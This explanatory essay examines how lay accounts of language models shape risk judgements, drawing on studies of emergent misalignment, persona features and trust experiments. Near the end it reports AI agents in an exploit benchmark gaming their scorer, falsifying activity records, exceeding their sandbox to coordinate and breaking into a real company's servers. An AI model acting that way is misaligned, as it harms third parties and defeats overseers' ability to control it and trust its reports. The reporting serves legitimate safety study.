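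The theory predicts that training on an example of a prompt and a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would reply in that way. Someone who slips security flaws into code without telling the user is probably malicious or careless, while someone who writes the same code because the user asked for it is following instructions. This would explain why framing the insecure code differently prevented emergent misalignment. The theory also fits the finding that a model trained to use archaic names for birds later gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s.

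But people can easily think of a suitable character once they know the result. The theory also doesn't explain why the same training changed Ministral so much and Qwen hardly at all. Experiments inside the networks test the theory better, because researchers can alter a supposed character and see what happens. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after training on bad advice, and found a feature typical of toxic characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models removed most of the misbehaviour.

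Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did similar experiments on four open models. They searched a million web documents for the text most closely related to the features responsible for the misalignment, and found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a small set of such internal patterns throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding the patterns to a model that had received no bad examples raised it to as much as 45.4%. The harmful character seems to have been available before the models were trained on bad advice, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a neutral core.

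Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant character in the internal activity of three open models. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded 1,200 answers for each role. They then averaged the internal activity for each role and identified the direction in which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, with the ordinary Assistant almost at the consultant end. They found nearly the same direction in a version of one model that had only been pretrained.

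Pushing a model's activity away from the Assistant's end made it more likely to fully adopt other identities. Models also drifted that way in ordinary conversation, especially when users were in emotional distress or pressed the model to reflect on its own workings. In one simulated conversation, the drift ended with Llama 3.3 70B encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activity within its normal range reduced such replies without reducing the model's abilities. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant.

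The person account is therefore partly right, because treating the Assistant as a character can help to predict what a chatbot will do. But it is wrong about how stable that character is. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that much of the Assistant persists when a model plays four other roles, but not when it writes a story. Someone who trusts a chatbot's character after many calm exchanges may find that it changes in a distressing conversation. Some of the chatbot's friendliness is also a product decision. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* acknowledges that the company trains Claude to respond warmly.

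### What a model can report about itself

If a chatbot's replies are those of a character, its statements about itself may describe the character rather than the machine. Marks and colleagues give several examples. Claude has written about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar. A Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Claude's false account of how it adds two numbers is a less obvious case of the same problem because it sounds plausible.

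Lawyers have nevertheless used such statements as evidence. Ball describes a complaint against Google in which the publishers Hachette and Cengage say that Gemini "confirmed" that its training data included N. K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season*. A person usually knows whether they have read a book, but Ball argues that Gemini doesn't know whether it was trained on one, because a model can't consult its training data. This may be too strong, since Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that respond to familiar names, and a model could have a similar signal for a familiar book. But if Gemini produced long passages that match the novel, they would be far better evidence than its statement.

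A model's self-reports can sometimes be informative. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the internal pattern for a particular concept to Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. Under the best conditions, the most successful model detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time. This suggests that models have a limited and unreliable ability to report on their internal activity, so each report has to be checked against other evidence. Self-reports are also difficult to rely on because, as Lu and colleagues found, questions about a model's own workings are among those that push it away from its usual character.

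### Mistakes about responsibility

People who think of a model as an ordinary program tend to assume that someone wrote its behaviour. If a chatbot praises Hitler, they may infer that an engineer told it to. That inference can be wrong, because training can produce behaviour that nobody wrote or intended, as the experiments on bad advice show. The same belief can also lead people to excuse a company too easily when investigators find no offending line of code. Developers can be negligent in choosing the training data, testing the model or deciding whether to release it, even if they never wrote a harmful rule.

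Treating a chatbot as a person shifts responsibility onto it. Molloy objects to "Grok apologizes" because it lets the bot take the blame while the executives who approved the product avoid questions. A chatbot can't pay damages or lose its job, so blaming it leaves the people it has harmed with no remedy. Air Canada tried to shift blame to its own chatbot in a similar way after it gave bad advice, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. X eventually blocked Grok from generating sexualised images in public posts, which it could have done before anyone asked for an apology.

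## Experiments on how explanations change trust and reliance

Molloy objects to the phrase "Grok apologizes" because she thinks such wording changes how readers judge a chatbot and its makers. Cheng's survey couldn't establish such an effect, because participants chose their own metaphors. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to hear different accounts. If the groups are large enough, they should be alike in other ways, so the accounts probably caused any clear difference in their later answers.

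### Three videos about one technology

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested three accounts of language models, each presented in a video. In November 2024 they recruited 470 American adults through Prolific, screening out anyone with a background in computer science, and randomly assigned each person to watch one of the videos or none. The videos were each under five minutes long, with the same narrator and nearly the same opening and ending, and all three explained that models learn from enormous amounts of text.

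In the machine video, the narrator says that models "simply predict what word comes next" and explains how with the phrase "My favorite summer activity is going to the". The word "favorite" suggests something pleasant, "to" suggests a place, and "summer" narrows down which place. The model then picks a likely word, such as "beach". The script describes pretraining accurately but leaves out post-training.

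The tool video covers what models are useful for and how to word a request. The companion video presents models as people. Its narrator says talking to a model is like talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you", and ends by calling models "social and intelligent beings". The model appears as a robot in this video and as a plain box in the other two.

Chen and colleagues based the videos on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. The companion video fits the intentional stance only loosely, because the narrator asserts that the model cares but predicts little from that claim.

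Participants then rated language models from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable) on 40 capacities, such as having intentions, remembering and feeling tired. The researchers sorted the 40 capacities into three groups based on which ones people tended to rate alike.

| Capacities | After the companion video | All other participants |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and knowing things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
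| Emotional, such as holding beliefs and having free will | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The overall difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn some conclusions beyond what it told them. But the emotional rating of 2.15 was still close to the bottom of the scale, so most viewers evidently didn't believe that a chatbot has feelings.

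The machine video didn't lower the ratings. The emotional ratings were already low, but the cognitive ones had plenty of room to fall. Apparently, people can hear that a model just predicts words and still think that it knows things and reasons. Writers who use the next-word account to lower the public's view of AI may therefore have less effect than they expect.

Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings (4.95, against 4.47 for those who saw none). The videos portrayed the same technology very differently, so this extra confidence is poor evidence that viewers had learned something true.

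The videos also affected trust. When participants rated the statement "I trust the results from LLMs", the companion group gave the lowest average, 4.31, and the tool group the highest, 4.77. This doesn't fit Bender and Inie's warning that human-like language leads to too much trust. Perhaps describing a machine as a caring friend gives people little reason to think it gets its facts right. The description could still encourage other kinds of trust, such as a willingness to share secrets, which this statement doesn't measure.

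Chen and colleagues also gave the machine group a short test. One question was about how language models generate text, and the wrong options were copying text, using search engines and following strict rules. These are close to the stored-answers and program accounts. But the other groups didn't take the test, so the experiment can't show whether the video persuaded anyone to give up those accounts.

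### Whether people act on an answer

Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Someone may distrust a chatbot but copy its answer to meet a deadline, or trust it but still check with a doctor. The usual aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting good answers and rejecting bad ones. Low reliance isn't a good result in itself, because a person who rejects every answer also rejects the correct ones.

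In August 2025 Chen and colleagues measured reliance with the same videos and 604 new participants. Each person answered eight difficult two-option questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. With each question they saw an answer from a fictitious language model called Theta. The researchers had prepared these answers so that half were wrong and half contradicted themselves, including some of the right answers and some of the wrong ones. In one contradictory answer, Theta said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and then that the area has completely banned diving.

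Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, with averages for the four groups ranging from 74.4% (tool) to 76.6% (companion). If the videos had no effect, differences at least this large would still arise by chance about 49% of the time (p = .487). In the first experiment, the tool video had produced the most trust and the companion video the least, but this pattern didn't carry over to how often the new participants followed Theta.

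Contradictions made a much larger difference. Across the whole sample, agreement fell from 85% for consistent answers to 62% for contradictory ones. It fell further in the machine group, from 87% to 57%, and this additional drop is unlikely to be chance (p = .004). However, it is small in practical terms. Each participant saw four contradictory answers, and the machine group accepted about 2.3 of them on average, compared with about 2.5 for the whole sample.

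The machine script may explain this. Someone who pictures a database expects stored text that somebody has already checked for sense. Someone who has just learned that a model builds its answer word by word, with some chance involved, may more readily believe that the end of an answer contradicts the beginning. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The result also doesn't show that the machine video produced appropriate reliance. Half of Theta's contradictory answers were correct, so participants couldn't improve their scores just by rejecting them. Participants were generally bad at spotting errors, agreeing with 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones. The questions touched on common misconceptions, which may explain the gap, but it could also be chance (p = .056).

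The companion video again raised people's ratings of models' mental capacities, by about as much as it had nine months earlier. Using Theta partly reversed this increase. Among people who saw the companion video, the average rating for cognitive capacities was 5.83 from those who rated models before the questions and 5.41 from those who rated them afterwards. Ratings in the tool group fell similarly. A few minutes with an unreliable chatbot may therefore change people's view of its abilities as much as a video does, although Theta contradicted itself far more often than a current product would.

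### Crime as a beast or a virus

The companion effect appeared in both of Chen's experiments, but the effect on contradictory answers comes from only one. Older research on metaphors shows why a single result about wording needs to be replicated.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, gave people a paragraph about rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. The opening described crime as a beast ravaging the city for some readers and as a virus for others, and the rest of the text was identical. Readers then chose the best response from a list. Those who had read about a beast were more likely to choose enforcement, such as more street patrols or longer prison sentences, over reforming schools or creating jobs. Very few thought the metaphor was important to their decision, and those who couldn't remember it were affected just as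 much.

If one forgotten word can change people's views on prison sentences, a word such as "autocomplete" might change their views on AI. But Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, questioned the design of the original experiments. The paragraph that readers saw contained other metaphors, such as "defense systems have weakened", which could support the picture of either a beast or a virus. The experiments also had no neutral version and didn't record what readers thought beforehand.

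Steen and colleagues ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a version that called crime a "problem", and wrote another set of texts without the supporting metaphors. In the first two experiments, they also asked participants for their preferences before giving them anything to read. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the text used.

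Their first three experiments had about a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but only about a 28% chance of detecting a small one. They calculated that they needed at least 967 people for a fair chance of detecting a small effect. The fourth experiment was large enough for this, and it also detected no effect.

In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied with two new experiments. They found that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first studies, and that the metaphors still influenced people's reasoning after accounting for this shift. They concluded that researchers need up-to-date measures of opinion and carefully controlled texts. Another possible objection is that "problem" is a poor neutral word because it is less vivid than "beast" as well as less metaphorical, though that wouldn't explain why Steen's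 readers responded to "beast" and "virus" in the same way.

The effect of a single metaphor is evidently small if it exists, and it depends on the text, the date and how researchers score the answers. This dispute is a reason to doubt that changing one word in a headline would have the same effect as Chen's companion video. It doesn't cast doubt on the video's own effect, because Chen's five-minute videos are a much stronger intervention. Steen's finding that any text about crime shifted opinion also applies to experiments on AI. When only one group watches or reads something, the difference between the groups may come just from thinking about the subject. Chen and colleagues could check for this by comparing the videos with one another.

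### Warnings with and without a mechanism

Products such as ChatGPT and Gemini carry a short notice that AI can make mistakes. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning changes how people judge answers about health. They preregistered their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data. Of their 500 American participants, 116 saw only the usual notice. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing one risk and giving an example of a bad chatbot reply to a health question. In one example, a user mentions a partner and plans to start a family, and the chatbot's reply treats the partner as a husband.

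Some participants read cards about the risks of language models in general, and others read cards about risks specific to health. Separately, some participants first read cards explaining the mechanism behind the risks, for instance that models generate text from probabilities and have a limited ability to trace their sources. Every participant then read the same five scripted health conversations and rated 11 statements about trust on a 5-point scale. They also rated how confident they were in deciding when to use a language model for health information.

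Average trust was 2.73 among participants who read cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the notice. The table gives the differences as d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

| Comparison | Trust | Confidence about when to use a model |
|---|---|---|
| Any cards, against the notice alone | d = −0.45 (p < .001) | d = −0.14 (p = .227) |
| Health risks, against general risks | d = −0.26 (p = .021) | d = 0.06 (p = .689) |
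| Mechanism explained, against not explained | d = −0.21 (p = .071) | d = −0.06 (p = .773) |

Explaining the mechanism had no significant effect on trust at the usual threshold of p < .05, though a second statistical test gave p = .046. The estimated effects of explaining the mechanism and describing health risks were almost the same size, and the threshold that separates them is arbitrary, so the results don't show that only describing health risks works. Explaining the mechanism may well have lowered trust slightly, but a larger experiment would have to confirm it.

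No group in this experiment read about the mechanism alone. Chen's machine video is closer to a pure explanation, and people who watched it felt more positive about language models than people who saw no video (4.98 against 4.48 on a 7-point scale). Zhou's cards lowered trust, but each risk card included an example of a bad answer. The two experiments suggest that examples of failure make people warier, and that explaining how a model works without such examples does not necessarily have that effect.

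Some participants distrusted the mechanism cards because of their own experience. One objected that language models "will tell me the source sometimes". A chatbot with web search can do this, which doesn't contradict a card about what the model can do on its own. But an explanation of the model can look false to someone who knows only the product. Other participants drew conclusions that the cards didn't support. One took an example about privacy to mean that an AI could pull up a real person's medical records.

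Zhou and colleagues had predicted that the cards would make people more confident about when to rely on a model. Confidence didn't rise, and the average was slightly lower among those who read the cards (3.85 against 3.97). Many participants wrote that they would check important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how. They had learned from the cards that the system was less reliable than they had thought, but not which answers to doubt. The experiment also measured only participants' confidence in their judgement, not whether they could tell a good health answer from a bad one, so the drop in trust may have made them more accurate or merely more suspicious.

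Participants rated how comfortable they would be using a language model and an ordinary web search for five kinds of tasks. The cards shifted preferences away from language models for medical questions and help with living with an impairment, but for companionship, participants preferred language models to search whether or not they had read the cards. Someone who wants company may not care much about factual errors, so warnings about the model's accuracy are likely to have little effect on the people who treat it most like a person.

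Before the warnings, Zhou and colleagues gave everyone two multiple-choice questions about generative AI. Among people who saw only the notice, those who scored lowest trusted language models the most and were the most confident about when to use them. The cards reduced low scorers' trust more than high scorers', which narrowed the gap. Only the high scorers became more confident after reading the cards. These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers ran at least ten, so a few could look significant by chance. The confidence result (p = .001) would still be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but the trust result (p = .033) would not.

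### Knowing less and wanting AI more

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found a pattern like the one in Zhou's low scorers in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. In most of their studies, people who knew less about AI were keener on AI products. But when they asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers to target with such products, all chose the customers who knew more about AI.

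In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI and then rated how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its text as written). Ratings were 0.05 points lower for each additional correct answer, or about half a point lower for ten. Another study compared 27 countries and found more enthusiasm for AI where fewer people had AI skills. The relationship weakened but didn't disappear when the researchers accounted for each country's level of development.

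Tully and colleagues think people who know less about AI are more interested in using it because it seems magical to them. Suppose an AI predicts how funny people will find a joke. Someone who doesn't know how this works may imagine that the machine has a sense of humour and feel awe, while someone who knows about pattern matching sees no need for a sense of humour and is less impressed. In their surveys, people who knew less did see AI as more magical, and seeing it that way went with greater interest in using it. But in one study, people who knew more were keener on using AI for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities.

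All of this evidence is correlational, because the researchers measured people's knowledge and didn't change it. Careless answers could also produce part of the pattern. Someone who clicks at random does badly on a knowledge test and gives middling answers about AI when an attentive person might say "never". In the student study, 42% of participants failed an attention check. The result remained significant when they were excluded, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

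Tully and colleagues warn that efforts to demystify AI may reduce its appeal. Chen's machine video is a rough test of that causal claim. It explained word prediction to people who knew little about AI, and they ended up more positive about language models. They were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15, against 4.70 for people who saw no video). This result does not support the warning, although a five-minute video is much shorter than the years of learning that may separate high and low scorers on a test.

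### Trusting an answer and fearing for society

Chen et al. and Zhou et al. asked about trust in a model's output, not about catastrophic risk or regulation. A person might trust a chatbot's medical answers because it seems very capable, and for the same reason worry about what malicious people could do with such systems. Someone who thinks chatbots are useless might see no danger in them, or might think it dangerous that companies are deploying them.

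One of Tully's surveys, of 1,000 people, measured both willingness to use AI and fear of its effect on humanity. People who knew less about AI were more interested in using it, but they were also more afraid of it and thought it less capable. These relationships were weak, as the published statistics imply that knowledge accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in interest and 1.3% in fear. Still, the results show that greater willingness to use AI can go with greater fear of it, so a change in one doesn't reliably indicate how the other has changed.

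Experts who know more about AI safety research tend to be more concerned about AI risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics, and asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Another was scalable oversight, a set of methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

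Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Respondents who knew the concept better tended to agree less that claims of catastrophic risk are overstated (correlation −0.23). Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

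Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. The data fit the reverse explanation equally well, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. A correlation of −0.23 leaves about 95% of the variation unexplained. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. They knew the terms from their work and were far more concerned than everyone else, so this small group may account for much of the correlation. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied.

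In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four texts and measured their opinions before and after. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the programmer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extreme risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects.

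Field takes this as a sign that experts have settled worldviews which resist new arguments, but the experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading stage, about 22 for each text, and comparing groups that small would usually detect only large effects. Russell, Joy and Aschenbrenner were also arguing that the technology is dangerous, which is different from explaining how a language model produces its answers. To test whether such an explanation changes people's views on catastrophe or regulation, researchers could show Chen's machine video to a random half of a large sample and then ask everyone about both topics.

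## Whether risk judgements drawn from each account fit the record

Researchers can also test the four accounts themselves, without recruiting participants. Each account implies that some dangers are likely and others impossible. Researchers can check these implications against the public record of what these systems have done, which was substantial by late 2026.

### What each account implies

Someone who holds the stored-answers account has reason to worry that the store might include private records, copyrighted books or instructions for a weapon. But a store can't return a source that nobody wrote, or solve a problem that nobody has solved. Someone who holds the next-word account has reason to worry about fluent nonsense and prejudices copied from the training text. People who believe that a model only predicts the next word will also conclude that it can't reason through a hard problem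 or pursue a goal for days.

Under the program account, people cause every fault. The dangers are bugs, hackers and companies that write bias into their code, and a programmer can fix a fault permanently by finding and correcting the bad line. The person account brings to mind the dangers that people pose, such as lying and ambition. It also encourages trust in a system that has behaved well for a long time, or that has passed an exam only an expert could pass.

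| Account | Dangers it leads people to expect | Dangers it leads people to dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Copied books, leaked personal data, dangerous or outdated entries | Invented sources, solutions to new problems |
| Next word | Invented facts, imitated prejudice, errors on unusual requests | Expert-level reasoning, plans pursued over days |
| Program | Bugs, biased rules, tampering by hackers | Behaviour that nobody wrote, faults that return after a repair |
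| Person | Lies, resentment, a wish for power or freedom | Mistakes no competent person would make, sudden changes of character |

These conclusions follow from the accounts, but people who hold an account may not draw them, as the Searchlight answers about "hallucination" showed.

### Invented sources and copied text

The next-word account explains invented citations well. A reference has a regular form, with surnames, a year, a title and a journal, so a model can produce a likely-looking one whether or not the work exists. Lisikh lists made-up court cases among the results of what he calls statistical guessing, and lawyers have cited such cases in court filings. The stored-answers account gives no reason to expect invented citations.

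The person account is a poor explanation of fabricated references. A student who fabricates a reference usually knows it is false and hopes nobody will check. A user who thinks of a chatbot this way may ask it whether a reference is real and accept its assurance, although the same process produced both the reference and the assurance. Checking a library catalogue is much safer.

The next-word account correctly predicts that models can invent references, but it is less helpful for judging how often they do. Training can make a model less likely to invent things, as Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that favour declining to answer when a name is unfamiliar. A search tool can also supply real references. Users therefore need measurements of a particular product to know how common the error is.

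The stored-answers account is a better guide to the risk of copied text. It leads people to expect that a model might reproduce a book, and Llama 3.1 70B did reproduce a Harry Potter novel almost perfectly. Someone who pictures a model guessing each word from loose statistics would hardly expect that. Both accounts oversimplify how a model works, but they help people anticipate different risks, so a person who relies on either one will miss some.

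### Novices in a laboratory

Many people worry that chatbots could help amateurs make biological weapons. The stored-answers account suggests that a chatbot would help little more than a search engine does, since both draw on the same web. The person account suggests a bigger effect. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post from METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. A human with that score could greatly help a beginner.

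*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants received goals but no instructions. The main outcome was whether they completed three tasks that model part of the work of making a virus.

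Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The difference was not significant, but with only nine successes, the trial couldn't measure the effect precisely. The results are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or raising it to 2.6 times as much.

Other results favoured the models slightly. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (p = .059), and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and in 21 of these a larger share of the model group completed the step. In an analysis added after seeing the data, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

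The chat logs help explain why expert-level test scores didn't lead to more success. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they frequently recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source, perhaps because videos show how to move the hands. A virologist who could troubleshoot better than 94% of colleagues would presumably also know which materials to order, so the same test score can be much weaker evidence of general competence in a model than in a person.

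Experts made the same mistake in their forecasts. While the trial was under way, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict its result (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group, the latter about five times the true figure. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%.

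The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's result. This small change seems sensible because the trial tested beginners working alone, who are only one possible source of an outbreak. The median forecaster expected a 7% success rate with models if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030.

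Models help novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models outperformed novices with only the internet, and even outperformed experts. That contradicts the idea that a chatbot adds nothing to a search engine. The laboratory trial therefore supports a narrow claim, that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners little practical help with difficult laboratory work. It is poor evidence of how much later models would help beginners, or how much any model would help a trained biologist.

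### Predictions of limits

Some people use a simplified account to predict what language models will never do. Bender and Koller's 2020 claim about simple addition was out of date within the year. Lisikh makes a broader claim in a column that dates from July 2025 or later, since it mentions Grok's "MechaHitler" posts. He writes that models "cannot deduce because their architecture doesn't implement logical inference", and that neither scale nor added tools will change this.

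Mathematics offers a way to check these judgements. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model can't get credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong, so the errors may have lowered the first score. But they can't account for most of the rise, because if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were unanswerable, a model that solved all the others would still have scored 58%.

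A defender of Lisikh could reply that a correct final answer doesn't prove that a model deduced it. But if a model can answer correctly without deduction, its inability to deduce doesn't show which problems it can't solve. As with the argument about meaning, that inability therefore can't reassure people who worry about what the system might do.

Lisikh also lists several alternatives that he thinks could lead to real thinking, including "agentic AI", which works towards a goal, receives feedback and improves by trial and error. But developers were already training language models in roughly this way when he wrote; OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, came out in September 2024. His argument from the limits of word prediction therefore left out a stage of training that he considered promising.

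Predictions from the training task work better when they are more modest. McCoy's group correctly predicted where GPT-4 would be weaker, without claiming that it would always fail there. Observations about current products can also be useful. One reader of Piper's essay in The Argument reported that Claude Code was "shockingly good" but couldn't really operate software through its windows and menus. This describes one product in early 2026, so anyone repeating it later needs to check whether it is still true.

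### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an AI agent has to exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to have no access to the internet or to one another. Many of them got round both restrictions, and hundreds attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

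Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents used a shared internal service as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. The agents divided up the work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. Others looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and succeeded on a small scale.

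OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this activity to tasks the agents couldn't solve. None of the company's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but some had read on the internet that the scorer would also check how an agent got its flag, and they spread this claim on the board. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents' days of hacking didn't improve their scores.

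This record is hard to reconcile with three of the accounts. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws, so they can't simply have looked them up. They also kept joint projects going for days, which few people would expect of a machine that only guesses the next word. Each command they issued was still a series of predicted tokens, but knowing this would not have helped anyone foresee the attack.

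The program account also fails to fit the record. In May, agents set up a message board during training. In early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI's security team blocked one route they had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the board. By 8 July the agents had a new one. The team had fixed faults in ordinary software, but the agents' tendency to look for such faults was in the models' weights.

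OpenAI found that agents' attempts to probe their surroundings, and to contact one another without permission, became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Nobody had written that tendency in as a rule. The company thinks the contact started when models carried over habits from other training, in which agents were supposed to work together.

Other organisations have reported similar behaviour. In a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs (Cross, *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, 2026). In October India's cybersecurity agency announced that AI models under test had entered Indian organisations' live systems and read confidential records (The Straits Times, *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says*, 2026). The agency learned of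 this from the AI companies, because none of the organisations had noticed.

### "No understanding, so no danger"

Piper complains that writers use the next-word account to dismiss people who fear that AI might act against human interests. These writers argue, roughly, that a text predictor understands nothing and so can't be a threat. Even if it understands nothing, it doesn't follow that it can't be a threat. The translation system that turned "good morning" into "attack them" led to an arrest, which was a harm whether or not the system understood Arabic.

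Harm depends on what a system does and what it is connected to. A reckless command does nothing in a plain chat, but it can delete files if software runs it.

In later experiments, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. The model's weights stayed the same, so a lack of understanding in them can't explain the drop.

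The agents in the Indian cases also needed little ingenuity. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that they got in through familiar weaknesses, such as passwords and keys left exposed in public code. According to the agency, the AI exploited these "faster, more exhaustively and at greater scale than human attackers". An agent can keep trying for as long as someone pays for the computing, even after a human intruder might have given up.

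A more careful version of the argument is that poor understanding limits what a system can do, and so limits the damage it can cause. This can be true in particular cases, such as the biology trial, where the models' wrong advice about materials probably held some participants back. But this is a claim about capability, so researchers have to test it for each task and each generation of models rather than infer it from the philosophical claim that models lack understanding.

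### "It acted like an agent, so it has a mind's motives"

The person account at least makes the attack on Hugging Face imaginable, because agents that recruit one another and hide their tracks resemble human conspirators. Their written reasoning can also sound human. When one agent found the message board, it wrote "OH MY GOD!" and announced that it had found others. But a model trained on people's writing will tend to produce an excited sentence at such a moment, so the sentence is no better evidence of a feeling than Grok's apology was.

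In Dennett's terms, it is useful to treat the agents as trying to satisfy the scorer, because this explains why the activity centred on tasks no model could solve and why agents carried on after they had the right flag. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked. Human motives such as greed or a wish for revenge explain much less. India's agency found attacks for financial gain, but the motive in those cases belonged to criminals who had deliberately used AI tools.

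The agents' apparent scruples also didn't reliably predict their behaviour. One agent wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. People also set aside their principles when someone seems to be in charge. A different agent objected on ethical grounds to sending a dataset's owner one polite email, while others were breaking into servers. Other agents read the same board, wrote "clearly unethical. We won't", and left, so an observer couldn't have inferred a stable character for the group from any one agent.

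Some early coverage made the opposite mistake. In July, Fortune (2026) said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. The records published in August show that agents had repeatedly described the attack as outside the scope of their task. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead anyway. Fortune was broadly right that the agents were trying to complete a task, but they still broke into a company's servers while doing so.

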